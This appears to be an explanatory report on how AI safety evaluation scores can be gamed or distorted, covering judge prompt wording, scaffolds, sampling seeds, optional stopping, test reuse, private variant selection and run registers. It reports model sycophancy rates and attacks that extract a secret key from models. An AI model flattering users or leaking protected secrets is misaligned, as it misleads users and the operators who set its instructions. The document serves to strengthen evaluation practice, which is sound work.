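Correlation between a judge's scores under two prompts is the wrong check for a release gate. If the second prompt adds the same amount to every score, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the increase may still push a model over the limit. This weakens the counterevidence from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, which reports that a judge's scores under an original and a paraphrased prompt were more than moderately correlated.

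A team also cannot be sure that writing a better definition of harm will control the judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new context or a changed safety definition. They found that the judges seldom changed their verdicts when the new material differed from what they already treated as safe. Together with Zhang's results, this suggests that a judge's verdict may change because of phrasing that should not matter, yet stay the same when a change of policy should alter it.

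### Answer format, scaffold and scorer

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) varied more of the configuration in a preregistered experiment with 60,112 scored answers from six models. The test items covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it), and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds.

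Gringras reports a smaller experiment in which five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Scores were about 5 to 20 points higher for open-ended answers. The models avoided bias in 94.3% of multiple-choice answers and 99.2% of open-ended ones, avoided common misconceptions in 79.3% and 85.0%, and resisted sycophancy in 33.7% and 53.3%. The bias gap is the smallest, but switching to open-ended answers cut the failure rate from 5.7% to 0.8%.

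The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in the open-ended version. A team that wants to present Opus as the safer model can do so by choosing the open-ended format.

These gaps reflect a change of scorer as well as format. A simple rule extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, and no person rescored the open-ended set. Because each format normally comes with its own scorer, the results show what happens when a team swaps one ready-made test for another, but they don't show that models behave better when they answer freely.

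Of the three scaffolds, only map-reduce greatly changed the average safety score. It splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and then combines the answers. It lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more failure for every 14 questions. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and in the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's draft. Each of these lowered the average by 0.8 points, which was small enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points in either direction.

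Part of that drop comes from the test rather than the model. Gringras traced the calls and found that the answer options reached at most 4% of those that handled sub-questions, so in nearly all of them the model was answering something closer to an open question. On 200 items, a version of the scaffold that passed the options along recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. An organisation whose product uses a scaffold that drops the options still gets the worse answers.

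The average also hides opposite changes in individual models. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items. Across the five models with sycophancy data, the average changed by only 0.4 points. A platform therefore can't assume that a scaffold will affect one model the way it affected another.

A safety score can improve while behaviour becomes more dangerous. The refusal test rewards models for answering its 375 safe requests and refusing its 125 unsafe ones, so the safe requests dominate the combined score. Map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points, but Llama 4's refusals of the unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

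An early version of the study scored refusals by keyword search, which Gringras later replaced with the language-model judge named in the preregistered plan. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. For example, it found leaks of sensitive information in 39.3% of the scaffold calls examined, while the judge found them in 4.4%. It also showed DeepSeek refusing borderline requests 14.2 points less often, while the judge showed it refusing them 3.6 points more often. Keyword search is unreliable on long answers from agents because a model can discuss a request at length without complying and without using a stock refusal phrase.

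The treatment of unreadable answers can reverse a scaffold's measured effect. The ReAct scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he left them out.

Averaging many tests and scaffolds into one safety score may not make the result reliable. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score with a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models rather than the particular tests and scaffolds used. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is very wide partly because the calculation includes only five models. A combined score could still be useful, but it is a poor basis for a release decision because its reliability could be anywhere from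 nil to very good.

The study has other limits. None of its tests measured dangerous abilities such as giving weapons advice, and the scaffolds were simple versions written for the experiment. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points, but the drop remains clear.

### Sampling settings and the snapshot

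A language model usually picks each word partly at random. The temperature sets how random the choice is, and the seed is the starting number for the random draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen (2026) ran each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four small models, once for every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For 24.9% of prompts on average, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs.

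Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. With two labels instead of three, 11.4% of prompts changed verdict if partial help counted as harmless, and 17.8% if it counted as harmful. Even at temperature 0, which should make a model choose the most likely word every time, labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers probably caused some of these changes, and the judge caused some too. For one model, all five answers were identical on 154 prompts, but the judge labeled those identical answers differently on 9 of them.

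When a quarter of prompts change verdict, the harmful rate can move by less than 25 points because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 10 of the fraud team's 200 requests draw a harmful answer half the time and the others always give the same result, the rate typically moves by about 0.8 points from run to run. That is much less than the changes caused by judge wording, but still a large part of a 2-point margin.

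How the team combines repeated answers can matter more. Larsen treats the majority label as the truth and finds that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agrees with it 92.5% of the time. Majority voting suits questions with one right answer, but it can hide a risk in safety tests. If a request draws a harmful answer one time in five, a majority vote over five answers labels it harmless about 94% of the time, yet a user who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A platform should therefore report both the average rate of harmful answers and the share of requests that drew at least one.

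Larsen's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more stable. Copyright requests were again the least stable group, which fits Zhang's finding and suggests that unclear cases often cause problems.

The configuration also includes the model snapshot and how a team runs it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) told models to keep a key secret and then tried to extract it with 1,000 attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. The researchers also tested compressed copies of open models, which store each number with fewer bits and so cost less to run. One 4-bit copy of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 15% of attacks, and a 4-bit copy from a different supplier revealed it in 58%. Newer models may behave differently, but a team that tests the full model and releases a compressed copy has not tested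 what it released. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 security papers and found that 73.6% left the exact model version unclear.

### LLM hacking

A researcher can measure how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion only if the right one is known. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that people had already labelled, so the right conclusions were known. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from how a language model is configured to label data. The term echoes "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one is significant, and does not refer to breaking into computers.

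Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations, θ̂(φ) the conclusion that configuration φ leads to, and θ* the true conclusion. The risk is the chance that a configuration picked at random gives a wrong conclusion:

Risk = P(θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*), with φ drawn at random from Φ.

Feasibility concerns one particular wrong conclusion, θ′. It equals 1 if at least one configuration φ in Φ gives θ̂(φ) = θ′, and 0 otherwise. An honest team that picks one configuration faces the risk, but a team that wants to report θ′ can search for a configuration that produces it, and will be able to find one whenever feasibility is 1.

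In Zhang's results, Sonnet passes with six wordings and fails with six when the limit is 15%. Whichever verdict is correct, the risk is therefore 50% and the feasibility of the wrong verdict is 1.

Baumann and colleagues used 18 models and several prompts per task to label texts for 37 tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto leans left or right on economics. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The risk of reaching a different conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference in 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. Even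 with only the seven best models, some combination could produce a false difference or hide a real one in close to 70% of cases.

The design applies well to safety scoring because in both settings a language model labels texts and an analyst tests whether the share of one label differs between two groups. In a safety comparison, the groups are answers from the old model and the new one. Missed differences were more common than false ones for nearly all of the models, and they are also the more serious error for a safety team. Purely random labels missed 93% of the real differences in a comparison by Baumann and colleagues, so a judge that guessed at random would pass almost every dangerous model at a "not significantly worse" gate.

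These percentages don't carry over to safety evaluation platforms, because the study used political texts rather than answers to requests for fraud advice, its models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers created about half of the hypotheses themselves by splitting texts on keywords. Errors were also most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, so a platform's error rate depends on how many of its comparisons fall near that threshold.

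Zhang's largest swings came from changes in exact wording within a broad style of prompt. That seems compatible with another result, in which the style itself (brief or detailed, with or without examples) accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Using the same prompt to compare two models removes part of the wording's effect, because a strict wording raises both models' rates. In Zhang's table, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and Sonnet varies by only about 7 points across the 12 prompts, while the two models' own rates vary by 24 and 17 points. Judging the old and new models with the same prompt therefore gives a platform some protection, but not enough for a 2-point margin.

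### Running every reasonable configuration

Specification curve analysis reports the results of all reasonable analyses instead of just one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) credits it to Simonsohn and colleagues in 2020, and credits the closely related multiverse analysis to Steegen and colleagues in 2016. Researchers used to list and run the alternative analyses by hand, which took a lot of work. A platform that already runs every combination in a settings file has most of what it needs to do a specification curve analysis.

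The first step is to list the choices and the reasonable options for each, before anyone sees a result. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) allows researchers to leave out combinations of options that are invalid, unjustified or redundant, and requires the rest to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Under this rule, twelve wordings of one definition of harm belong on one curve, because they are attempts to measure the same thing. A model with a map-reduce scaffold, the same model without one, and a compressed copy are different products, so each needs its own curve.

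Leaving out specifications that can't be justified can change the conclusion of a multiverse analysis. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only defensible specifications. One finding of fragility survived, the second proved to have come from unjustifiable specifications, and the third reversed. A safety team could similarly distort its results by adding lenient judges until the model passes in most configurations. The share of configurations a model passes depends on who chose them, and it isn't the probability that the model is safe.

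Next, the platform finalises the list of configurations and then runs them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) shows how software can enforce this order. AI agents reanalysed 324 finance papers, and one agent had to finalise the list of alternatives before any agent could estimate one. No agent checked its own work, and a script checked the files after each step. These precautions matter if a platform lets an AI model propose the configurations, since *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* found that the conclusions of AI analysts could be steered. The platform should save both the list and the prompt that produced it.

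The number of configurations can grow quickly. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed 960 combinations to reanalyse a single study. But many safety configurations can share the same answers. If the fraud team uses five seeds, six judge wordings, two judge models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, it has 120 configurations, but each model has to answer the 200 requests only five times, once per seed. The judges then make 12,000 calls per model, and comparing the two ways of treating unreadable answers requires only arithmetic.

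If running the full set of configurations is too expensive, the platform can run a random sample, as long as the software draws it and the team can't redraw it. If a model would fail under 10% of configurations, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing all of them.

The platform then sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which options produced each one. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses this layout, with a grid under each curve for the three choices that most often overturned the original finding. The table below illustrates it using Zhang's data, with Sonnet as the old model and GLM-5 as the new one. Each row gives the difference between their harmful rates under one judge prompt.

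| GLM-5 minus Sonnet (points) | How the judge assesses an answer | Expert persona | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | As a whole | Yes | 1 |
| −0.2 | As a whole | Yes | 2 |
| 0.0 | As a whole | No | 1 |
| +0.2 | As a whole | Yes | 3 |
| +0.9 | As a whole | No | 2 |
| +1.2 | As a whole | No | 3 |
| +2.1 | Claim by claim | Yes | 1 |
| +2.4 | Claim by claim | Yes | 3 |
| +3.5 | Claim by claim | Yes | 2 |
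| +3.6 | Claim by claim | No | 2 |
| +3.7 | Claim by claim | No | 1 |
| +7.2 | Claim by claim | No | 3 |

With a margin of 2 points, and ignoring chance variation, GLM-5 is acceptable under every prompt that assesses the answer as a whole and unacceptable under every prompt that assesses it claim by claim. Exact wording had the largest effect on each model's own rate, but the result of this comparison depends on the method of assessment. The team can now read the answers on which the two methods disagree and work out which method is right. It would not have known to do this from a single score.

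Each point on the curve also needs its own confidence interval. The spread between points shows how much the result depends on the configuration, but it can be narrow even when the test has so few items that every estimate is very uncertain.

Gringras's specification curve covered 18 specifications, one for each combination of three sets of tests, three sets of models and two treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce was significantly worse than direct answering in all 18, while the small effect of ReAct was significant in only 12, so readers can rely far more on the map-reduce result.

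### One standard configuration or the whole spread

The simpler remedy is to fix one configuration for everyone, much as Booking.com requires the owner of an experiment to name its metrics beforehand. This takes little work, makes scores from different teams comparable, and stops teams from picking a lenient judge. It also removes what Baumann and colleagues call feasibility, because teams have no other configurations to search through.

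Using a standard judge doesn't remove the risk of a misleading score. If that judge uses the wording under which DeepSeek V3 scored 13.3%, the platform will pass the model every time, and repeated runs will make the result look reliable. Teams may also train models to score well with that judge.

Running the full set of configurations shows whether the standard one is lenient, but it doesn't produce a single pass or fail for the release decision. The organisation needs to set a rule in advance for when configurations disagree. It could require a pass under every configuration, which is cautious but means that one badly worded judge prompt can block a harmless model. Or it could use the standard configuration's verdict and send the model to a reviewer if more than, say, a tenth of the other configurations give the opposite verdict.

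Using both seems best, with the standard configuration alone for everyday tests during development and the full curve added for every release decision. Even a score far from the limit can depend on the wording. In Zhang's results, GLM-5 scored 7.9% under one wording, far below the 15% limit, and 26.6% under another. Running the curve only when a score is close to the limit could miss such cases, although it would save money and Baumann and colleagues found most errors near the threshold. Running it only after a bad result would be worse, because passing scores would never be checked.

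Neither approach can find a fault that every configuration shares. While testing commercial scaffolds, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The scoring code extracted a capital letter as the answer, so when a reply began "I can determine that", it recorded "I" as the choice. Correcting the code reduced the gap to 15 points. The specification curve had not revealed the error, and Gringras found it only by reading the raw answers beside their scores.

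## Rerunning tests, stopping early and choosing which run to report

Even with a fixed configuration, a team decides how many requests to send, when to stop, and which run to show to the people who approve the release. If it makes these decisions after seeing scores, it can get a passing result for a model that should fail.

Suppose the customer-service model's true harmful rate is 7%, and the team runs the fraud test five times, each time with 200 fresh requests. Chance will typically move each score by about 1.8 points, and the lowest of the five will average about 5%, the same as the old model's score. If the team reports only the lowest score, anyone who inspects that run will find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that the team left out the other four.

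### Stopping at a welcome result

Optional stopping means checking a test's results while it is running and ending it once they are favorable. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the classical figures for a trial of two equally effective treatments, with a significance test at equally spaced points.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
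|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Ten separate tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. Checking a single test ten times as data accumulates gives a false positive less often, because each check includes all the earlier data. But the chance of a false positive keeps rising with more checks, and a researcher who can continue forever is certain to find a significant difference eventually.

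The online textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* credits the calculation to Armitage and colleagues in 1969. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, mistakenly gives 19% for five looks, which is the figure for ten.

Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had analysed the results of 33 while the trial was running. Researchers on 38 of the trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had none. These medical researchers worked from written protocols, so a product team with a live dashboard is unlikely to do better without help.

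On a safety platform, the harm from stopping early depends on the rule for releasing a model. A non-inferiority rule releases a model only if testing shows that it is not worse than a reference by more than a set margin. If a team tests at a one-sided 5% level and stops at the first pass, it will wrongly pass a model exactly at that margin about 13% of the time when it checks the results up to five times, and about 17% of the time when it checks up to ten times.

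A "not significantly worse" gate is much easier to exploit, because a small sample rarely shows a significant difference. If the team checks the results after only 40 requests per model, a new model whose harmful rate has doubled from 5% to 10% will pass about 86% of the time. The team can stop early without waiting for a favorable result, and may sincerely say it did so to save money.

### How often experimenters stop on the result

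*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) looked for this behaviour on Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform. The study used daily records of 2,101 experiments from 916 customer accounts, all started in April 2014. Customers could end an experiment at any time, and the dashboard showed a "confidence" figure equal to one minus the one-sided p-value.

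Experiments with strong results might end sooner for good reasons, so a link between confidence and stopping is weak evidence that people stop because of the confidence figure they see. Berman and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, using the fact that the dashboard rounded its figures. An experiment at 89.4% appeared as 89%, and one at 89.6% appeared as 90%. Whether an experiment falls just above or just below 89.5% is practically random, so a sudden jump in stopping at that point must come from people reacting to the displayed number.

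They found such a jump at 90%, where the odds of stopping rose by a factor of 5 to 8. They estimate that 57% of experimenters whose tests came near that level stopped because of it, which raised the share of false discoveries among those experimenters' significant results from 33% to 42%. Another version of the study, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, gives 73% for the share of experimenters and a rise in false discoveries from 33% to 40%. The jump at 90% also appeared in only 9 of the 15 window widths that the researchers tried. The rise in false discoveries is therefore better established than the exact share of experimenters who caused it.

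Experimenters were more tempted to stop a test when the new version was winning. They then stopped at the lenient confidence levels of 90% and 95%, but when the new version was losing, stopping jumped only at the strictest level.

A later study of another platform, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, examined 2,270 experiments by 242 firms and found essentially no evidence of p-hacking, although its simulations indicated that it could have detected a modest amount. It suggests that organisational learning and economic incentives may explain the contrast with academic research. For a platform where people do stop early, *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level are false, mainly because about 70% of the tested changes have no effect, rather than because of early stopping.

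No comparable study exists for safety evaluations, but their incentives probably lead to more early stopping. A shop that adopts a useless web page loses sales, while a team that wrongly passes a model gets to release it on time and may never learn of the mistake.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Telling people not to look is one remedy. Another is to calculate results that remain valid however often people look. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh take the second approach. They call a p-value always valid if, when there is no real effect,

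P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s for every s between 0 and 1,

where T is the moment at which the user stops, chosen by any rule that relies on the data so far. "Stop as soon as p falls below 0.05" is one such rule, and with an always-valid p-value it produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. The method went live on a large commercial platform in January 2015. Adobe later built a service on the same principle, as Maharaj and colleagues describe.

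*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the mathematics as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes money on the null hypothesis being false, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, the average wealth of many such bettors stays at $1. If more than 5% of them could reach $20 and stop there, the average would be above $1, which is impossible. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. In general, the test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α.

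A safety team could use this to show that a model's harmful rate is below a limit of 5%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is 5% or more, and the team bets that it is 2%. After each answer, it multiplies its wealth by the probability of that answer under the 2% rate, divided by its probability under the 5% rate:

- harmless answer: 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03
- harmful answer: 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4

A team that starts with $1 reaches $20 after 97 harmless answers in a row. Each harmful answer cancels the gains from about 30 harmless ones. A model with a true rate of harmful answers of 1% would typically pass after about 140 requests, and one with a rate of 2% after about 250. A model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

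This flexibility requires more requests. A team could get the same 5% protection with only 59 if it fixed that number beforehand and required every answer to be harmless. But then a single harmful answer would fail the model, and the team couldn't add more requests to make up for it.

The 2% in the example is a guess. A bad guess doesn't invalidate the test, but it makes the wealth grow more slowly. Johari and colleagues therefore spread the bet over many possible effects. Their test, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, calculates

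Λₙ = ∫ LRₙ(θ) dH(θ),

where LRₙ(θ) is how much more probable the first n observations are if the effect is θ than if there is no effect, and H sets how much of the stake goes on each θ. The test rejects when Λₙ reaches 1/α.

A confidence sequence is the corresponding range of plausible values, recalculated after every observation. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds one for a model's benchmark score by placing a separate bet against every possible score. The range contains all scores whose bets have not yet reached 1/α. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that the true score stays inside the range at every look.

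On a safety platform, the team could keep adding requests until the whole range for the model's harmful rate is either below the limit, in which case the model passes, or above it, in which case the model fails. If the money runs out first, the result is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a pass. To compare two models, the platform can apply the same rule to the difference in their harmful rates, with the non-inferiority margin as the limit.

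The null hypothesis must be that the model is too harmful, as in a non-inferiority test. Otherwise a team can stop early and count the lack of significant evidence of harm as a pass.

The added requests must also be drawn at random from a defined pool. Twenty rewordings of one fraud request don't count as twenty independent observations. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, treats each group of related items as one observation. Sampling more answers to the same 40 requests is legitimate too, but it only improves the estimate of the harmful rate on those 40. Hsu and Shekhar tried choosing the next question based on how earlier models had answered, and found that random choice sometimes did better. On a safety platform, random choice also prevents anyone from steering the selection.

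The guarantee covers only one continuous run. A team that abandons a losing run and starts again with a fresh $1 has made a second attempt, so the platform has to count restarts.

How much extra data a sequential test needs depends on how well the team could have planned a fixed test. Johari and colleagues compared their sequential test with fixed tests using data from over 40,000 A/B tests. The sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect size. But it was usually much shorter when the planner misjudged the effect size by 30% to 50%, an error the researchers consider quite likely. Safety teams rarely know beforehand how much worse a model has become, so they should often benefit from sequential testing.

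For a platform that sends requests in a few large batches, Pocock's corrected levels are simpler. In one of his examples, doctors compared two drug combinations for lymphoma at five planned points. At the last look, p was below 0.05 but above the corrected level of 0.0158, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive. *Sequential Analysis* also describes alpha-spending functions, which let researchers change the number and timing of looks during a study. But the decision to look must not depend on the results, which is hard to guarantee with a live dashboard.

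Bayesian tests, which update the probability of a hypothesis as data arrive, are another option. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, prove that these tests remain valid under continuous monitoring with proper stopping rules. On a safety platform, the tests would require a starting probability that a model is harmful, which should be chosen by someone other than the team that wants to release the model.

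### How a test wears out

Always-valid methods protect a test of one unchanging model, but teams usually change the model or its prompt after a bad score and retest it on the same items.

Suppose the new customer-service model gives harmful answers to 14 of the 200 fraud requests. The team reads those 14 and adds an instruction to refuse each kind of request they contain. The next run shows no harmful answers. If the instruction works only on close copies of those requests, the model will still give harmful answers to about 7% of customers' fraud requests. Repeated use can make a test less reliable even if the team sees only the overall score, because every score shows whether the last change improved results on these particular items.

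*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to slow this down. It uses a development set of items that the team can study freely and a holdout set that only the platform can read. The paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, does the following for each version the team submits.

1. It calculates the harmful rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the development rate. The team learns almost nothing about the holdout.
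3. If they differ by more, the team has probably overfitted the development set. The algorithm returns the holdout rate with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the platform retires the holdout.

The noise keeps any single holdout item from influencing the answers much. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true rate in the population the items came from, even if the team chooses each new version based on earlier answers. The team can ask an enormous number of questions, but the algorithm can correct an overfitted score only a limited number of times, and that limit grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size.

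In one simulation, the labels were assigned by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The reported accuracy was about 63% when an ordinary holdout was reused to select features, and about 50% with Thresholdout.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions. The platform displays only the best score so far. In terms of harmful rates, with a step size η, it works like this:

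- If the new version's rate is below the displayed rate by more than η, display the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η.
- Otherwise, display the old rate again.

A team that makes many tiny changes therefore gets no feedback about which ones happened to fit the test items. For n items and k submissions, the displayed rate differs from the true rate of the best version so far by at most roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), ignoring a constant factor.

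The Ladder suits a competition but is dangerous as a safety dashboard, because it repeats the old version's good score when a new version is worse. A platform could use the Ladder to help a team choose between candidates, but it would need a separate test of the version the team wants to release.

Both guarantees also need far more items than most safety tests have. With 200 items and 100 submissions, the Ladder's formula allows an error of about 37 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take more than two million items. Thresholdout would need tens of thousands for the same accuracy with a budget of 25 corrections. These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary use may produce smaller errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from reuse. But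 competitors saw scores, whereas safety teams often read the failed requests, which reveal much more. For a small safety test, replacing the items is more practical than using either algorithm.

### Testing many variants in private

A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test models privately before release and choose which to make public. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received scores 17 points apart, enough for other models to rank between them.

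LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied that its policy on pre-release testing was public, and that a developer who submits fewer models isn't being treated unfairly. It also objected to the paper's simulation of how much a developer gains by choosing the best of several variants. It said the simulation treated the variants as equally good, when the one with the highest score may really be better.

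The reply is partly right, because the winner's advantage combines real quality with luck. The experiment with identical copies shows that luck alone can change a ranking, but it can't show how much of Meta's result was luck. A fresh test of the chosen variant can separate the two, since luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

The same applies to safety scores. If a team tested 27 variants, each with a true harm rate of 7%, on 200 fresh requests each, the lowest score would on average be below 4%. Fresh tests of that variant would average 7%, so the score used to choose it can't also serve as evidence that it is safe.

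### Sealed test items

Fresh tests need items that the team hasn't seen. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a blind testing programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can voluntarily submit models, and NIST tests them on data that developers cannot access. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, and in return they learn how leading models perform on them.

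The programme begins with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. It will grow in four phases, the first of which will include only a limited number of outside models. So it is an example of how to run sealed tests, but it offers no results yet on whether models refuse harmful requests. NIST warns that early scores come from few datasets and should not be taken to predict performance in all real uses, and that publishing a score is not a government endorsement.

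Sealed items keep a developer from training on the test, but repeated submissions can still make them less reliable. A developer who can submit a model every day and see detailed scores can adjust it to the hidden items without reading them. An internal platform should therefore limit the number of submissions per sealed set and return only a pass or fail until it retires the set.

This conflicts with the team's need to see its model's harmful answers so that it can fix the problems. The platform can release the failed requests and answers, move those items to the development set, and write new ones for the next attempt. Writing new items costs money, particularly for weapons advice, where experts have to write them. People outside the team should also read a sample of the sealed answers, since scoring faults like the one Gringras found can't be detected any other way.

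### A register of every run

Sealed items and always-valid statistics both fail if a team can hide a bad run. The remedy is a run register that records every run, including failed, abandoned and unfavourable ones.

A platform is well placed to keep a log of runs because every run passes through it. It should create the entry when the run starts, before anyone knows the score. The entry records the snapshot, the rest of the configuration, the set of items, the planned number of requests and who started the run. When the run ends, the platform adds the score and the reason for stopping. Nobody can delete or edit an entry, and a correction appears as a new entry that refers to the old one.

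The people who approve a release should see the relevant history next to the score, such as "4.9%, lowest of five runs" instead of just "4.9%". They can then ask for the average of the five, which in the example at the start of this section would be close to the true 7%.

The register can't record tests run outside the platform. An engineer can test a model from a laptop, find a favourable configuration and then run it once on the platform. A company can limit this by keeping the sealed items on the platform and logging all requests to unreleased models, but can't prevent it entirely.

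Each entry also needs a label, either exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory run, the team may change anything and stop whenever it likes. A confirmatory run tests a claim such as "the new model's harmful rate is no more than 2 points above the old one's", and only confirmatory runs can support a pass. The team chooses the label before the run and can't change it afterwards. Otherwise, it could relabel a lucky exploratory run to support a pass, or dismiss an unlucky confirmatory run as exploratory.

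Before a confirmatory run, the team needs to fix a plan, a practice known as preregistration. The plan names the snapshot and configuration, the number of requests or the stopping rule, the margin, and how unreadable answers will be treated. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) note in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that McPherson gave doctors similar advice in 1974, telling them to write the number and timing of their looks at the data into the trial protocol. On a platform, the settings file already contains most of the plan, so the software can fill in much of the preregistration form.

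### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works in medicine because the patients' results don't exist when the researchers write the plan. But a researcher can test a language model at any time, so they can try a hundred prompts and pick the best before preregistering it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for studies in which a language model labels data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and then runs it on the first of them to be released. The researcher can't tune the prompt on that model before registering because the model doesn't exist yet.

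Thomas and colleagues tested the proposal on two tasks in which the effect was absent. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the second, models judged which of two days had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. Then they checked whether the same configuration produced a false effect on the next model.

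The false effect did not recur on a new model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task (74%) and 32 of 44 on the second (73%). The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok. When the researchers simulated someone cheating by registering the most promising configuration, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of the false effects. It detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

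The success rates look less impressive when compared with those for configurations picked without any search. On the diary task, about 24% of all valid results crossed the 53% line, so a configuration picked this way would have failed to produce a false effect 76% of the time. With only 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would cross the line about 31% of the time. The protocol therefore removed nearly all the benefit of searching for a favourable prompt on that task, but it didn't reduce the noise in the test. On the review task, only about 12% of all results were false effects, while 26% of hacked configurations worked again on the next model, so some of the benefit of searching remained.

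A researcher could also register many configurations privately and report only the one that still works. Thomas and colleagues point to two registries that guard against this. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and OSF makes registrations public after a set period. A company platform can do better by showing every plan a team has filed.

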